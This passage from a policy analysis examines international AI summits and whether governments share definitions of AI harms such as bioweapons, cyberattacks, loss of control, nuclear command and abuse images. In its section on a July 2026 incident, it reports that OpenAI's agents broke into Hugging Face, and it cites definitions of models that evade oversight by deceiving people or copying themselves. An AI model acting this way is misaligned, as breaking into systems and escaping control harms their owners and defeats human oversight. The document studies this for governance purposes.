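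Cyberattacks are therefore the harm most likely to rise in all four rankings at once. National self-interest would be enough to cause this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national security, and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention only later. But competition over AI limits how much governments would give up. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks that Washington and Beijing both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a means of competition to take "aggressive action together". They are more likely to warn each other about an attack than to stop building the models that make it possible.

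## What did the 2025 Paris summit change, and did differing threat perceptions cause it?

After the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, governments no longer warned about the most extreme harms of AI in their joint summit statements. At Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, they had warned that advanced models could help people make weapons or could escape human control. The Paris statement was mainly about access, jobs and energy, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Differing threat perceptions help explain the American refusal, but they explain the new agenda less well, because France began to set it months before Donald Trump won the 2024 election.

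### The four texts

None of the summit texts is legally binding, but they show which dangers governments were willing to name together.

| Summit | Main harms | Strongest words for extreme risk | Main promises | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models, disinformation, bias, threats to privacy | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Study shared risks, develop national policies, support a research network | 28 countries and the EU |
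| Seoul, May 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight, AI divides | "severe risks" | Identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals before the Paris summit | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI divide, concentrated markets, effects on jobs, energy use, false information | None | A platform for public-interest AI, research on energy and jobs, support for UN talks | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
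| New Delhi, February 2026 | Unequal access, lack of skills, demand for energy | None | Cooperate through voluntary initiatives | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |

The signatory counts come from official lists because other accounts differ. For Paris, the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave 60 countries and GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, gave 62, but the list from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58. For New Delhi, the list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 87. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined a few days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

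In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments said the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, intentionally or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also covered bias and privacy, and supported helping developing countries build AI capacity.

Ministers were more precise in Seoul. Their statement, included in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes two ways a model could pose severe risks. A model could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks become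 severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China signed neither of the Seoul texts, so it never endorsed the most specific description of extreme risks that came out of the summits.

The Paris statement has no thresholds and doesn't mention the plan to develop them. It also doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. The signatories still wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the earlier summits for their work on AI safety. But the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of public information.

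### What happened in Paris

Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called its own the AI Action Summit. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity. Britain had invited about 100 people from 30 countries, while France hosted more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries. The larger attendance made agreement harder but helped to attract investors.

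The French agenda had three main parts:

- **Investment.** France announced commitments of more than €109 billion for AI. The European Commission promised €50 billion on top of a private pledge of €150 billion.
- **Inclusion.** Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, founded a platform for public-interest AI to reduce digital divides.
- **Sustainability.** Governments discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed a plan to track it with the International Energy Agency.

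The organisers wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that they wanted to demystify AI, in a shift "from science fiction to reality". People who worried about loss of control could reasonably have taken this as a dismissal.

Macron defended the need for rules, but he described a European model of AI in terms of intellectual property, creativity and protecting children. CSIS notes that he chose these over fundamental rights and safety, on which the EU had based its approach since 2020.

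On 11 February, US Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He made four main points: American AI would remain the world's standard, heavy regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He also attacked the EU's rules on online content and data protection, which he said burdened American companies. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

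Vance did describe some dangers, mostly from foreign governments. In Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused hostile powers of using AI to censor speech, spy on users and strengthen their armed forces, and promised to block these efforts. He also warned other countries that cheap technology could tie them to an "authoritarian master". DW connected this warning with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose free model had contributed to a 17% fall in the share price of the American chipmaker Nvidia the month before. Vance's speech therefore fits the American harm ranking closely.

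Vance left before European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave the next speech. She also talked mostly about opportunity, saying that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

China signed the statement, as did India, which co-hosted the summit. Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said China was willing to work with other countries on AI security, according to PYMNTS. Signing required little of China. The statement calls for AI based on human rights, but China didn't have to change any of its rules on what chatbots may say.

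### Two different refusals

The Law Gazette noted that the US government gave no official explanation for refusing to sign the declaration. Reports suggest that it disliked both the declaration's subject and its politics. CSIS mentions objections to multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and environmental concerns. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* also reported American concern about the words "sustainable and inclusive AI".

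Britain gave fuller reasons for not signing. Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't deal well enough with AI's challenge to national security. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Clark (2025), the minister responsible for AI, said that Britain had worked hard to agree a text that balanced opportunity and security, but couldn't accept every part of the result. Britain did sign other agreements in Paris on sustainability, cybersecurity and AI's effects on workers.

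These objections are close to opposites. Britain wanted clearer language on governance and more on security, while the United States reportedly thought the text already had too much multilateral governance. Britain also signed a separate agreement on sustainability, one of the themes that reportedly bothered the Americans. GIGA is therefore misleading when it describes the refusals as a single shift by both countries towards national interests.

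Many people nonetheless suspected that Britain was following Washington. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported speculation that Britain wanted to stay close to the new US administration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to find anything in the text that Britain could disagree with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US".

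Britain's later behaviour gives some support to the suspicion. In February 2026 it signed the New Delhi declaration, which doesn't mention national security. If the lack of detail on security had been decisive in Paris, Britain should have refused again. Britain has also made the same choice as the United States at all four summits, signing at three and refusing in Paris. But four summits are too few to prove much, and the New Delhi text contains no language on global governance, so Britain couldn't object that such language was unclear. Britain may have had genuine objections in Paris and also found it easier to act on them because Washington wasn't signing either.

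Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye also signed at Bletchley but are missing from the Canadian list of Paris signatories. Their absence attracted far less attention, and a country that doesn't sign isn't always taking a position.

### What caused the change of agenda?

The order of events rules out some of the simpler explanations. In May 2024, the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. Joe Biden was still president, and DeepSeek had not yet released the model that shook the markets. A working group on AI governance, with members from 29 states, met for seven months to prepare for Paris, according to its French and Indian chairs (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*), so it must have started by about July 2024.

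Vance's speech didn't shape the Paris text either. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is a draft from 7 February, four days before he spoke, and is nearly identical to the final version. The draft already didn't mention weapons or loss of control. The main change in the final version was that the signatories no longer claimed to have worked towards a map of existing AI governance, and only took note of discussions elsewhere.

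The host's control of the agenda best explains what went into the text. France chose the name, the guests and the themes, and it had an obvious interest in AI investment. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) also describes the summits as having "host-driven agendas". Britain, under Rishi Sunak, had used the same freedom in 2023 to focus on frontier models.

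European fear of falling behind probably influenced how France used that freedom. In a background note from 7 February, the French president's office (Élysée, 2025) said it wanted Europe to attract AI businesses and produce its own international champions. This explanation is compatible with one based on threat perception, because governments can also see falling behind as a threat. But France and the United States shared this fear, so it isn't evidence that they ranked harms differently.

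DeepSeek's success may have strengthened this fear, or encouraged Europeans to think they could still catch up. It also gave Vance a reason to warn other countries about Chinese technology. But it came too late to explain the summit's name or main themes.

The evidence for industry pressure is thinner. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's move away from safety, but only after the summit, and a lobby group's approval doesn't show that the group caused the change. Seven technology companies belonged to the working group, alongside ten civil society organisations. Companies also disagreed with one another. Several launched products at the summit, and CSIS found that no company with a new safety framework presented it there, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". Companies may have had more influence in private, particularly on governments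 that wanted their investment.

The change of American administration explains the US refusal to sign much better than it explains the summit's agenda. Biden's government had signed the Seoul Declaration, in which leaders promised to promote gender diversity, environmentally sustainable technology and cooperation through the UN. Nine months later, the Trump administration reportedly objected to similar language. AI had advanced in the meantime, but that progress gave little reason to object more strongly to diversity or sustainability.

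Differing threat perceptions mattered because the new administration ranked AI harms differently from Biden's, and so had less reason to sign a text about inclusion and sustainability. But some of its objections may have been ideological, such as a dislike of the word "inclusive", rather than based on a judgement about what AI might harm.

Differing threat perceptions do much less to explain why extreme risks disappeared from the text. China, the EU, India and the United States already had different concerns in 2023, yet they all signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 23 had also joined the Bletchley Declaration, counting New Zealand, which joined late. Because these differences existed in both years, they can't by themselves explain why the texts changed.

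Inviting more governments brought in more that worried about exclusion. The number of African countries that signed rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris. This helps explain why the Paris text covers digital divides at such length, but not why it drops weapons and loss of control. In Seoul, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had supported a statement that covered both of those subjects as well as inclusion. France could have tried to keep both, and the same governments would probably have signed something about extreme risks if Britain had hosted.

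### Two verdicts on Paris

People who wanted the summits to focus on catastrophic risk thought Paris had abandoned safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme AI risks, urged countries not to sign the summit declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. CSIS reports that civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed. Models had become far more capable since 2023, and leaders now wanted to speed up. The first *International AI Safety Report* had come out shortly before the summit, and experts still discussed loss of control at side events, but leaders mostly talked about other things.

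Others thought Paris had corrected a narrow agenda set by a few rich states. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, called the move away from a focus on AI safety a "welcome shift" but found the summit disappointing. New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* welcomed the support of countries such as Brazil, India, Nigeria and South Africa. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres told the summit that power over AI sat "in the hands of a few" and that most developing countries were "left out in the cold". A summit that concentrated on the dangers of AI models would have left out the main problem of governments that lacked the computing power to build them.

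The second verdict is right about what needed adding, but it exaggerates how narrow the earlier summits were. Brazil, China, India and Kenya all signed the Bletchley declaration, which covered bias and development as well as catastrophe. Only eleven signatories, nearly all of them rich and either Western or allied with the West, joined the leaders' declaration in Seoul, but a much broader group backed the ministers' statement.

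The first verdict is right about the joint text but less accurate about what governments did afterwards. The EU's Code of Practice, which has rules on weapons and loss of control, came out five months after the summit, and the American and British institutes continued their tests. But these measures were national or European, and nothing in Paris followed up the plan for shared thresholds. For anyone who wanted an international agency, that plan was the most useful thing the summits had begun, and governments could have kept it while adopting a more inclusive text.

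### New Delhi goes further

India hosted the next summit in February 2026, with the word "impact" in its title. Its declaration contains even less about danger than the Paris statement. The words "risk", "safety", "rights" and "governance" don't appear in it. On security, the signatories say only that it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better, and they recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The Paris text had mentioned human rights and the UN's work on AI governance.

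The New Delhi Declaration requires almost nothing of its signatories and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Governments "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses and a network of scientific institutions, but they don't promise money or computing power for any of them. Countries that mainly feared exclusion therefore got a text that acknowledges their problem but makes no firm commitment to solve it. Investors did commit money, and Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, puts the infrastructure commitments announced at the summit at more than $250 billion. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

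The United States and China both signed the Indian declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, which suggests the text demanded little. The EU and all its members accepted it even though it doesn't mention rights, which their own AI law is built around. Nigeria and South Africa, which signed in Paris, are not on the Indian list of signatories, though twelve other African countries are.

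Nawar argues that Washington rejected the Paris statement because it could lead to supranational constraints, and accepted New Delhi's because it kept everything voluntary. This is only partly convincing, since the Paris statement was not binding either. The bigger difference is that the Paris signatories backed UN talks on AI governance and mentioned gender equality and sustainability, while the New Delhi signatories promised to respect national sovereignty. In New Delhi, the White House's Michael Kratsios could therefore reject global governance while his government endorsed the declaration.

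His speech can't have produced that wording, because it was already in a draft from 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). American diplomats may have influenced earlier drafts. But India had its own reasons to emphasise access, and a host that wants both Washington and Beijing to sign has a strong incentive to leave out anything either might reject.

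In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) see the New Delhi summit as continuing the move that began in Paris, away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions. They also dispute how inclusive it was. The summit recorded 600,000 participants and, unlike earlier summits, didn't require an invitation. But it coincided with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, and civil society groups had little part in the main discussions, while the heads of large companies spoke. On this evidence, a summit can move to the Global South and admit far more people without giving them much more influence over the agenda.

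### How to reform the summits

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they might ask to end the summits and rely on the UN and other existing bodies instead. But governments have announced hosts through 2028, and the next summit will take place in Geneva in 2027.

In a July 2026 assessment, Velasco and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, acknowledge that the Paris and New Delhi summits brought in more countries. They think the series still has too little lasting effect on policy because it depends on informal arrangements, the host's priorities and an improvised secretariat. They propose a permanent secretariat, agendas that hosts set together, technical meetings between summits, and two tracks of participation. They want to keep the summits open to a wide public while sustaining work on frontier models.

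A shared agenda, agreed in advance by several hosts, would have made it harder for France to let the work on thresholds lapse. A secretariat could also have reminded ministers of what they had planned in Seoul. The two tracks are more controversial. Governments that build or test frontier models might make faster progress on extreme risks if they met separately, but they could also recreate the small club that developing countries complained about. Much would depend on whether countries such as Kenya could join the technical work, and whether anyone would pay for the experts they would need to send.

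Alanoca and Okolo ask organisers to choose dates that more people can attend, involve civil society in planning the agenda, and help participants who can't easily afford a trip to Geneva or get a visa. These proposals could make the discussions fairer, but they wouldn't ensure that governments follow up on what they agree. A permanent secretariat would do more to make governments follow up, provided they gave it a budget and let it publish which agreements they hadn't kept.

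## Is any harm defined alike by enough governments?

Most governments already define AI-generated sexual images of children in nearly the same way. Among harms that could kill many people at once, their definitions are closest for terrorists' use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons and criminals' use of it to attack power grids or hospitals. But the United States, China and the EU have no common threshold for either. The United States and China have announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but they have not said publicly what counts as one.

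The number of governments needed depends on the harm. Police can act against abuse images in any country that bans them, and every additional country helps. A rule about frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China, which together host 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. A rule about AI in nuclear command needs only the nine states that have nuclear weapons.

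### Why low overall agreement doesn't settle the question

Kendall's W is a statistic that measures how closely several rankings agree. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical, and 0 if the ranks given to each item add up to the same total. The formula is W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where m is the number of governments and n is the number of harms. S is the sum of the squared differences between each harm's total and the average total.

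Here is an invented example with four harms: A is catastrophic harm, B is instability, C is the violation of rights and D is exclusion. Each government lists them from most to least important, in two imaginary worlds:

| | Profile one | Profile two |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| China | B, A, D, C | B, C, D, A |
| European Union | C, A, B, D | C, D, B, A |
| Global South | D, A, C, B | D, B, C, A |
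| Rank totals | A 7, B 10, C 11, D 12 | A 13, B 8, C 9, D 10 |

The average total is 10. In profile one, S is 9 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 14. In profile two, it is 9 + 4 + 1 + 0, which is also 14. With four governments and four harms, W is 168/960, or 0.175, in both profiles, which is very low agreement.

But negotiations would go very differently under the two profiles. In profile one, every government ranks catastrophic harm first or second, so a treaty about it would give each of them something it badly wants. In profile two, three of the four rank it last. The usual summary, that Washington fears one thing and Beijing another, also fits both profiles, because each government ranks the same harm first in both.

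Real governments fall somewhere in between. The EU kept its rules on extreme risks on schedule while postponing others, which looks more like profile one. Most developing countries seldom mention catastrophic harm, which looks more like profile two. The example also treats the Global South as a single government and groups bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control under A, although governments might agree about one of these and not the others. W also doesn't measure whether governments mean the same thing by A.

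### Six candidates

Looking at specific harms is therefore more useful. For each one, the table shows who names it in an official text, whether the definitions match, whether an outsider could check a threshold, and who would probably refuse a binding rule. The last column is a judgement based on how governments have behaved so far.

| Harm | Who names it | Do the definitions match? | Could an outsider check a threshold? | Who would refuse? |
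|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | United States, China, EU, and the ministers at Seoul | Mostly, except on how much help is too much | Partly, through laboratory tests | Washington, if tests were compulsory |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | United States, China, EU, some developing countries | For criminals and terrorists, but not for states | Partly, on mock networks | States that want to keep their own hacking tools |
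| Loss of control | EU in binding law, China in guidance, California | Loosely | Mostly after an incident | Washington, and perhaps Beijing if foreigners did the checking |
| AI in nuclear command | United States and China, in leaders' statements | On the principle that a human decides | No | Nuclear powers, if the rule involved inspection |
| Sexual abuse material and other harm to children | Nearly everyone | Closely for sexual images, poorly for the rest | Yes for images | Hardly anyone for images |
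| Deepfake fraud | China and the EU, in rules on labelling | On fraud, but not on deepfakes | Yes for missing labels, no for intent | Few, though many would distrust each other's use of the rule |

Governments can more easily agree on the harm from biological and chemical weapons, because almost every state has already renounced them by treaty. The ministers at Seoul, the EU's Code of Practice and TC260 all describe roughly the same danger, a model that helps someone obtain such a weapon, but they don't settle how much help is too much. Suppose 100 amateurs attempt a difficult laboratory procedure, and 5 succeed without AI while 12 succeed with it. The model has more than doubled the success rate, but raised it by only seven percentage points. Governments that agree about the danger could still disagree about this model, because a regulator whose threshold is a doubling would stop it and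 one whose threshold is an increase of ten percentage points would allow it. If the model also raised trained biologists' success rate from 60% to 66%, neither threshold would stop it on the basis of that group, although trained biologists are more likely to manage all the other steps to a weapon.

A threshold for cyberattacks is easier to test. Engineers can build a copy of a company's network, let a model attack it and see how far it gets, without endangering anybody. The NSA is preparing or already using such a threshold, but it is classified. The larger problem is that governments' definitions match only when the attacker is a criminal. Government analysts have caught hostile states using frontier models to automate cyberattacks, according to the opinion article that the Geneva think tank GCSP republished in July 2026. The United States and China both have agencies that break into foreign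 computers, and neither country is likely to accept a definition that covers its own hackers. Banning the underlying ability would also hurt defenders, who need it to find flaws before attackers do.

The EU's Code, California's law and TC260 all describe loss of control as models escaping or resisting human control, but the Trump administration mostly means commanders' control over their own equipment. Guo and Zhang's warning about governments using the same word for different things does apply here. Outsiders can sometimes confirm an escape after the event, though usually only if the company lets them see its records. Predicting one is much harder. The GCSP article calls loss of control the most debated of the extreme risks and the hardest to define.

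AI in nuclear command is the easiest harm to define in principle, since either a human or a machine decides to launch a nuclear weapon. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an officer who has three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation makes the decision only formally. No nuclear power would let foreigners watch its launch procedures to see how much thinking the officer does. A promise could still be worth having without inspections, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever the other side does.

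Governments agree far more widely on harm to children than on any other harm, at least when it comes to sexual images. A UN protocol from 2000, which both the United States and China have ratified, bans sexual representations of children made "by whatever means", and that wording can cover images from an AI model. A new EU law bans systems that produce such material, though it otherwise loosens the rules for companies. Investigators can usually tell whether an image is illegal by looking at it. The difficult cases are images of children who don't exist, which some countries treat more leniently than others. Governments agree much less on other harms to children. For example, Indonesia keeps under-16s off risky platforms, while other governments leave that decision to parents.

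Governments have defined abuse images better than any other AI harm, but an "IAEA for AI" would be poorly suited to policing them. A small, old image generator on a home computer can make them, so inspectors in a frontier laboratory would be looking in the wrong place.

Deepfake fraud is the least developed candidate for a shared definition. Almost every country punishes fraud, and a finance clerk who transfers money because of a fake video call from her boss is a victim anywhere. But governments regulate deepfakes for different reasons. The EU wants people to know when an image is artificial, while China's labelling rules target rumours as well as fraud, and other countries may treat as news what China considers a rumour. Inspectors can check whether a video has a label, but not whether its maker intended to steal. Washington's clearest mention of deepfake fraud is in Jacob Helberg's unscripted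 list of "real-world harms".

### Are the great powers converging on extreme risks?

The GCSP article reads the evidence more optimistically, arguing that policymakers in very different political systems keep arriving at the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. These are nearly the same as the EU's four systemic risks. Governments also increasingly use computing power to decide which models deserve attention, want those models tested before release, and expect companies to report serious incidents quickly. The article proposes a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, taken from a New York law, and notes that aviation and nuclear power have similar rules.

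The most concrete part of this argument concerns computing power. Several governments have written or proposed thresholds near 10²⁶ operations, and the article suggests an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, combined with evidence that a model's abilities go well beyond earlier ones:

| Text | Threshold in training operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Binding |
| President Biden's order | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
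| South Korea's AI Framework Act | About 10²⁶, along with capability and social impact | Law |
| TC260's framework | Near 10²⁶, according to the article | Guidance |
| Great American AI Act | Comparable | Discussion draft in Congress |

The EU's threshold is a tenth of the others in the table, and that difference decides whether a large class of models is covered. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 200 billion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens would need about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. It would count as a systemic risk in the EU but fall below every other threshold in the table. A model with a trillion parameters and the same training data would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed them all.

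Governments could agree on a computing threshold by splitting the difference, which is much easier than negotiating over values. But the American federal government has no such threshold. Trump's June 2026 order selects models using a classified test of their hacking ability, and the bill in Congress is only a draft. Officials could also agree on which models to examine without agreeing on what to look for. Washington and Beijing could both examine every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Washington might test its ability to break into computers while Beijing tested its answers about Communist Party history.

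The article also overstates agreement on its four dangers, which a heading calls risks "nobody disputes". The White House disputed the risk of loss of control when Kratsios dismissed "speculative risks". Mass manipulation may be even harder to agree on, because a Chinese official could apply the term to a foreign chatbot that criticises the party, and an American official could apply it to a Chinese chatbot that praises the party.

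*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) makes an earlier version of the convergence argument. It collects public statements from scientists, company leaders, officials and politicians, and finds people in both countries worried about AI that improves itself explosively or escapes human control. A paper by computer scientists at Peking University warned that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. US Representative Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

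Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic. Their study can therefore show that some people acknowledged these risks, but not how common such people were. Most of the starkest Chinese warnings came from academics. In one official text they quote, a 2024 document on chatbots, TC260 told companies to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but it also listed political content among the main risks.

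The Chinese and American governments have since moved in opposite directions. Chinese government bodies now describe in detail the dangers that mostly scientists were raising in 2024, though still only in guidance. The American government had just founded an AI Safety Institute then, but has now dropped "safety" from the institute's name. Scientists in the two countries probably agree about as much as they did before, but their governments have taken up their concerns at different times.

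### Whose AI is the danger?

A more basic objection to the convergence argument is that the United States and China can both fear AI-enabled attacks while each regards the other as the likely attacker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worries about Chinese models, and officials in Beijing worry about Anthropic's Mythos. A pact that reassured one government could easily make the other feel weaker.

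This suspicion extends to the talks themselves. Asia Times (2026) reported in the summer that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had proposed an AI dialogue because it feared losing the race. They also expected more American restrictions whatever happened at the talks. If negotiators think this way, they may treat a proposed definition of harm as an attempt to slow their country down.

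The objection is strongest for harms that states might commit deliberately and much weaker for terrorism, since neither government wants to arm terrorists. R. David Edelman, a former American official, has taken part for seven years in unofficial talks on AI and security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he says the talks rest on "mutual interest" without mutual trust, and that both countries are concerned about non-state groups using AI for biological weapons or hacking. He has heard from both Beijing and Washington that AI is moving too fast for government to keep up. Edelman doesn't speak for either government, and people who join such talks are more likely than most to believe in them. But his account fits the official texts from TC260 and the Seoul ministers, which also single out misuse by people outside government.

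Even a definition limited to terrorists would affect the United States and China differently. ABC News reported that Chinese companies are trying to win users worldwide with cheap open models, while most of the leading American models are closed. Because nobody can control who downloads an open model, a strict rule to keep dangerous models away from terrorists would hurt Chinese companies more. It could also hurt American plans, because Bessent wants the United States to develop more open models to compete with China's.

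Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the same outlet that a formal agreement might be close to impossible and wasn't needed yet. She thought Trump and Xi only had to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. That is a sensible aim for a first summit, but it is useful only if officials later follow it with something specific.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

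The two presidents have met three times this year and discussed AI each time. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump said they had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. When reporters asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Bessent was more specific that month, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the GCSP article. Rogue actors getting these models is the narrowest shared danger that either government has described in the talks, and so the easiest to define.

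U.S. and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September during trade talks, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington summit followed within days. Before it, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). But Xi urged safeguards and human control during his White House visit, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported, so Trump had either misunderstood or simplified China's position.

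At the summit, the United States and China agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

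In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

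At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails". Trump told NBC that "we didn't get into the definition" of the minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which relayed the interview.

The year's most substantial agreement, on military AI, also came out of Shenzhen, but it is still quite vague. AsiaOne quotes two versions of it from the same interview with Bessent. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, while in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Neither mentions nuclear weapons, though a nuclear strike would count as a major operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,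 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Defenders of this diplomacy can fairly say that definitions often come late. Ryan Hass, who interviewed Edelman for Brookings, calls the Biden administration's one attempt at an AI dialogue with China "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. With a working channel, officials could also build up a definition case by case, as they learn which events the other side considers worth a call. But each government decides for itself when to call, and one whose own laboratory has had an embarrassing accident has good reason to decide that it wasn't serious. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

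### Did the Hugging Face break-in bring governments closer?

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, between the first and second of these summits. The case fits most official descriptions of loss of control, and it was also a cyberattack, which governments already feared. That made it a good candidate to produce a shared definition, if any single event could.

It did get governments' attention, but each responded through its existing system. The EU's AI Office demanded documents, TC260 added a very similar case to its guidance, and Trump chose a nonbinding accord with the companies. None of these responses required a government to adopt another's definition.

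The United States and China announced their incident channel two months after the break-in, but the break-in can't have been the original reason for it. The Star reported that US officials were already considering a new channel before the Beijing summit in May, because of Mythos. The break-in may have made the channel more urgent, or encouraged officials to design it around incidents.

The break-in is more useful as a test of the definitions. It was far too small by itself to meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's duties on developers apply to a model still in testing. The GCSP article's proposed definition of a critical incident would easily cover the break-in, because it includes harmful autonomous cyberattacks and behaviour outside intended limits. Nobody outside the American and Chinese governments knows whether the channel between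 them would require Washington to warn Beijing about a similar escape. The two governments could begin by settling that case, which might be easier than agreeing on what loss of control means in general.

### The four points from Geneva

The talks between Washington and Beijing leave out almost everyone else, whereas the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026 was open to all member states. Its two co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET published:

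| Area | What the co-chairs observed | Does it define a harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Development | AI holds promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access | No, it doesn't specify the risks |
| Divides | Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit | It describes a harm that officials can measure, but sets no threshold |
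| Human rights | Governments must consider rights, and especially the protection of children from AI-related harms, throughout the life of an AI system | It names the victims, but not the harms |
| Cooperation | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone | No, it is about how to work together |

The third area comes closest to covering abuse images, the best-defined candidate, but "AI-related harms" could also mean an addictive chatbot or an unfair exam-marking system. Governments only have to "consider" the protection of children, so it would be hard to show that any had failed to do so. None of the four areas mentions weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The co-chairs can't fairly be blamed for this, because they were summarising two days of speeches by governments that mostly wanted to discuss other subjects.

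The second area reflects what those governments wanted to talk about, and it is the easiest to measure. Officials can count a country's data centres, engineers and internet connections, and could in principle agree on a minimum. But this harm differs from the others because a shortage of data centres in Malawi, for example, would not mean that anyone had broken a rule.

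## Could an international agency be built on what is shared?

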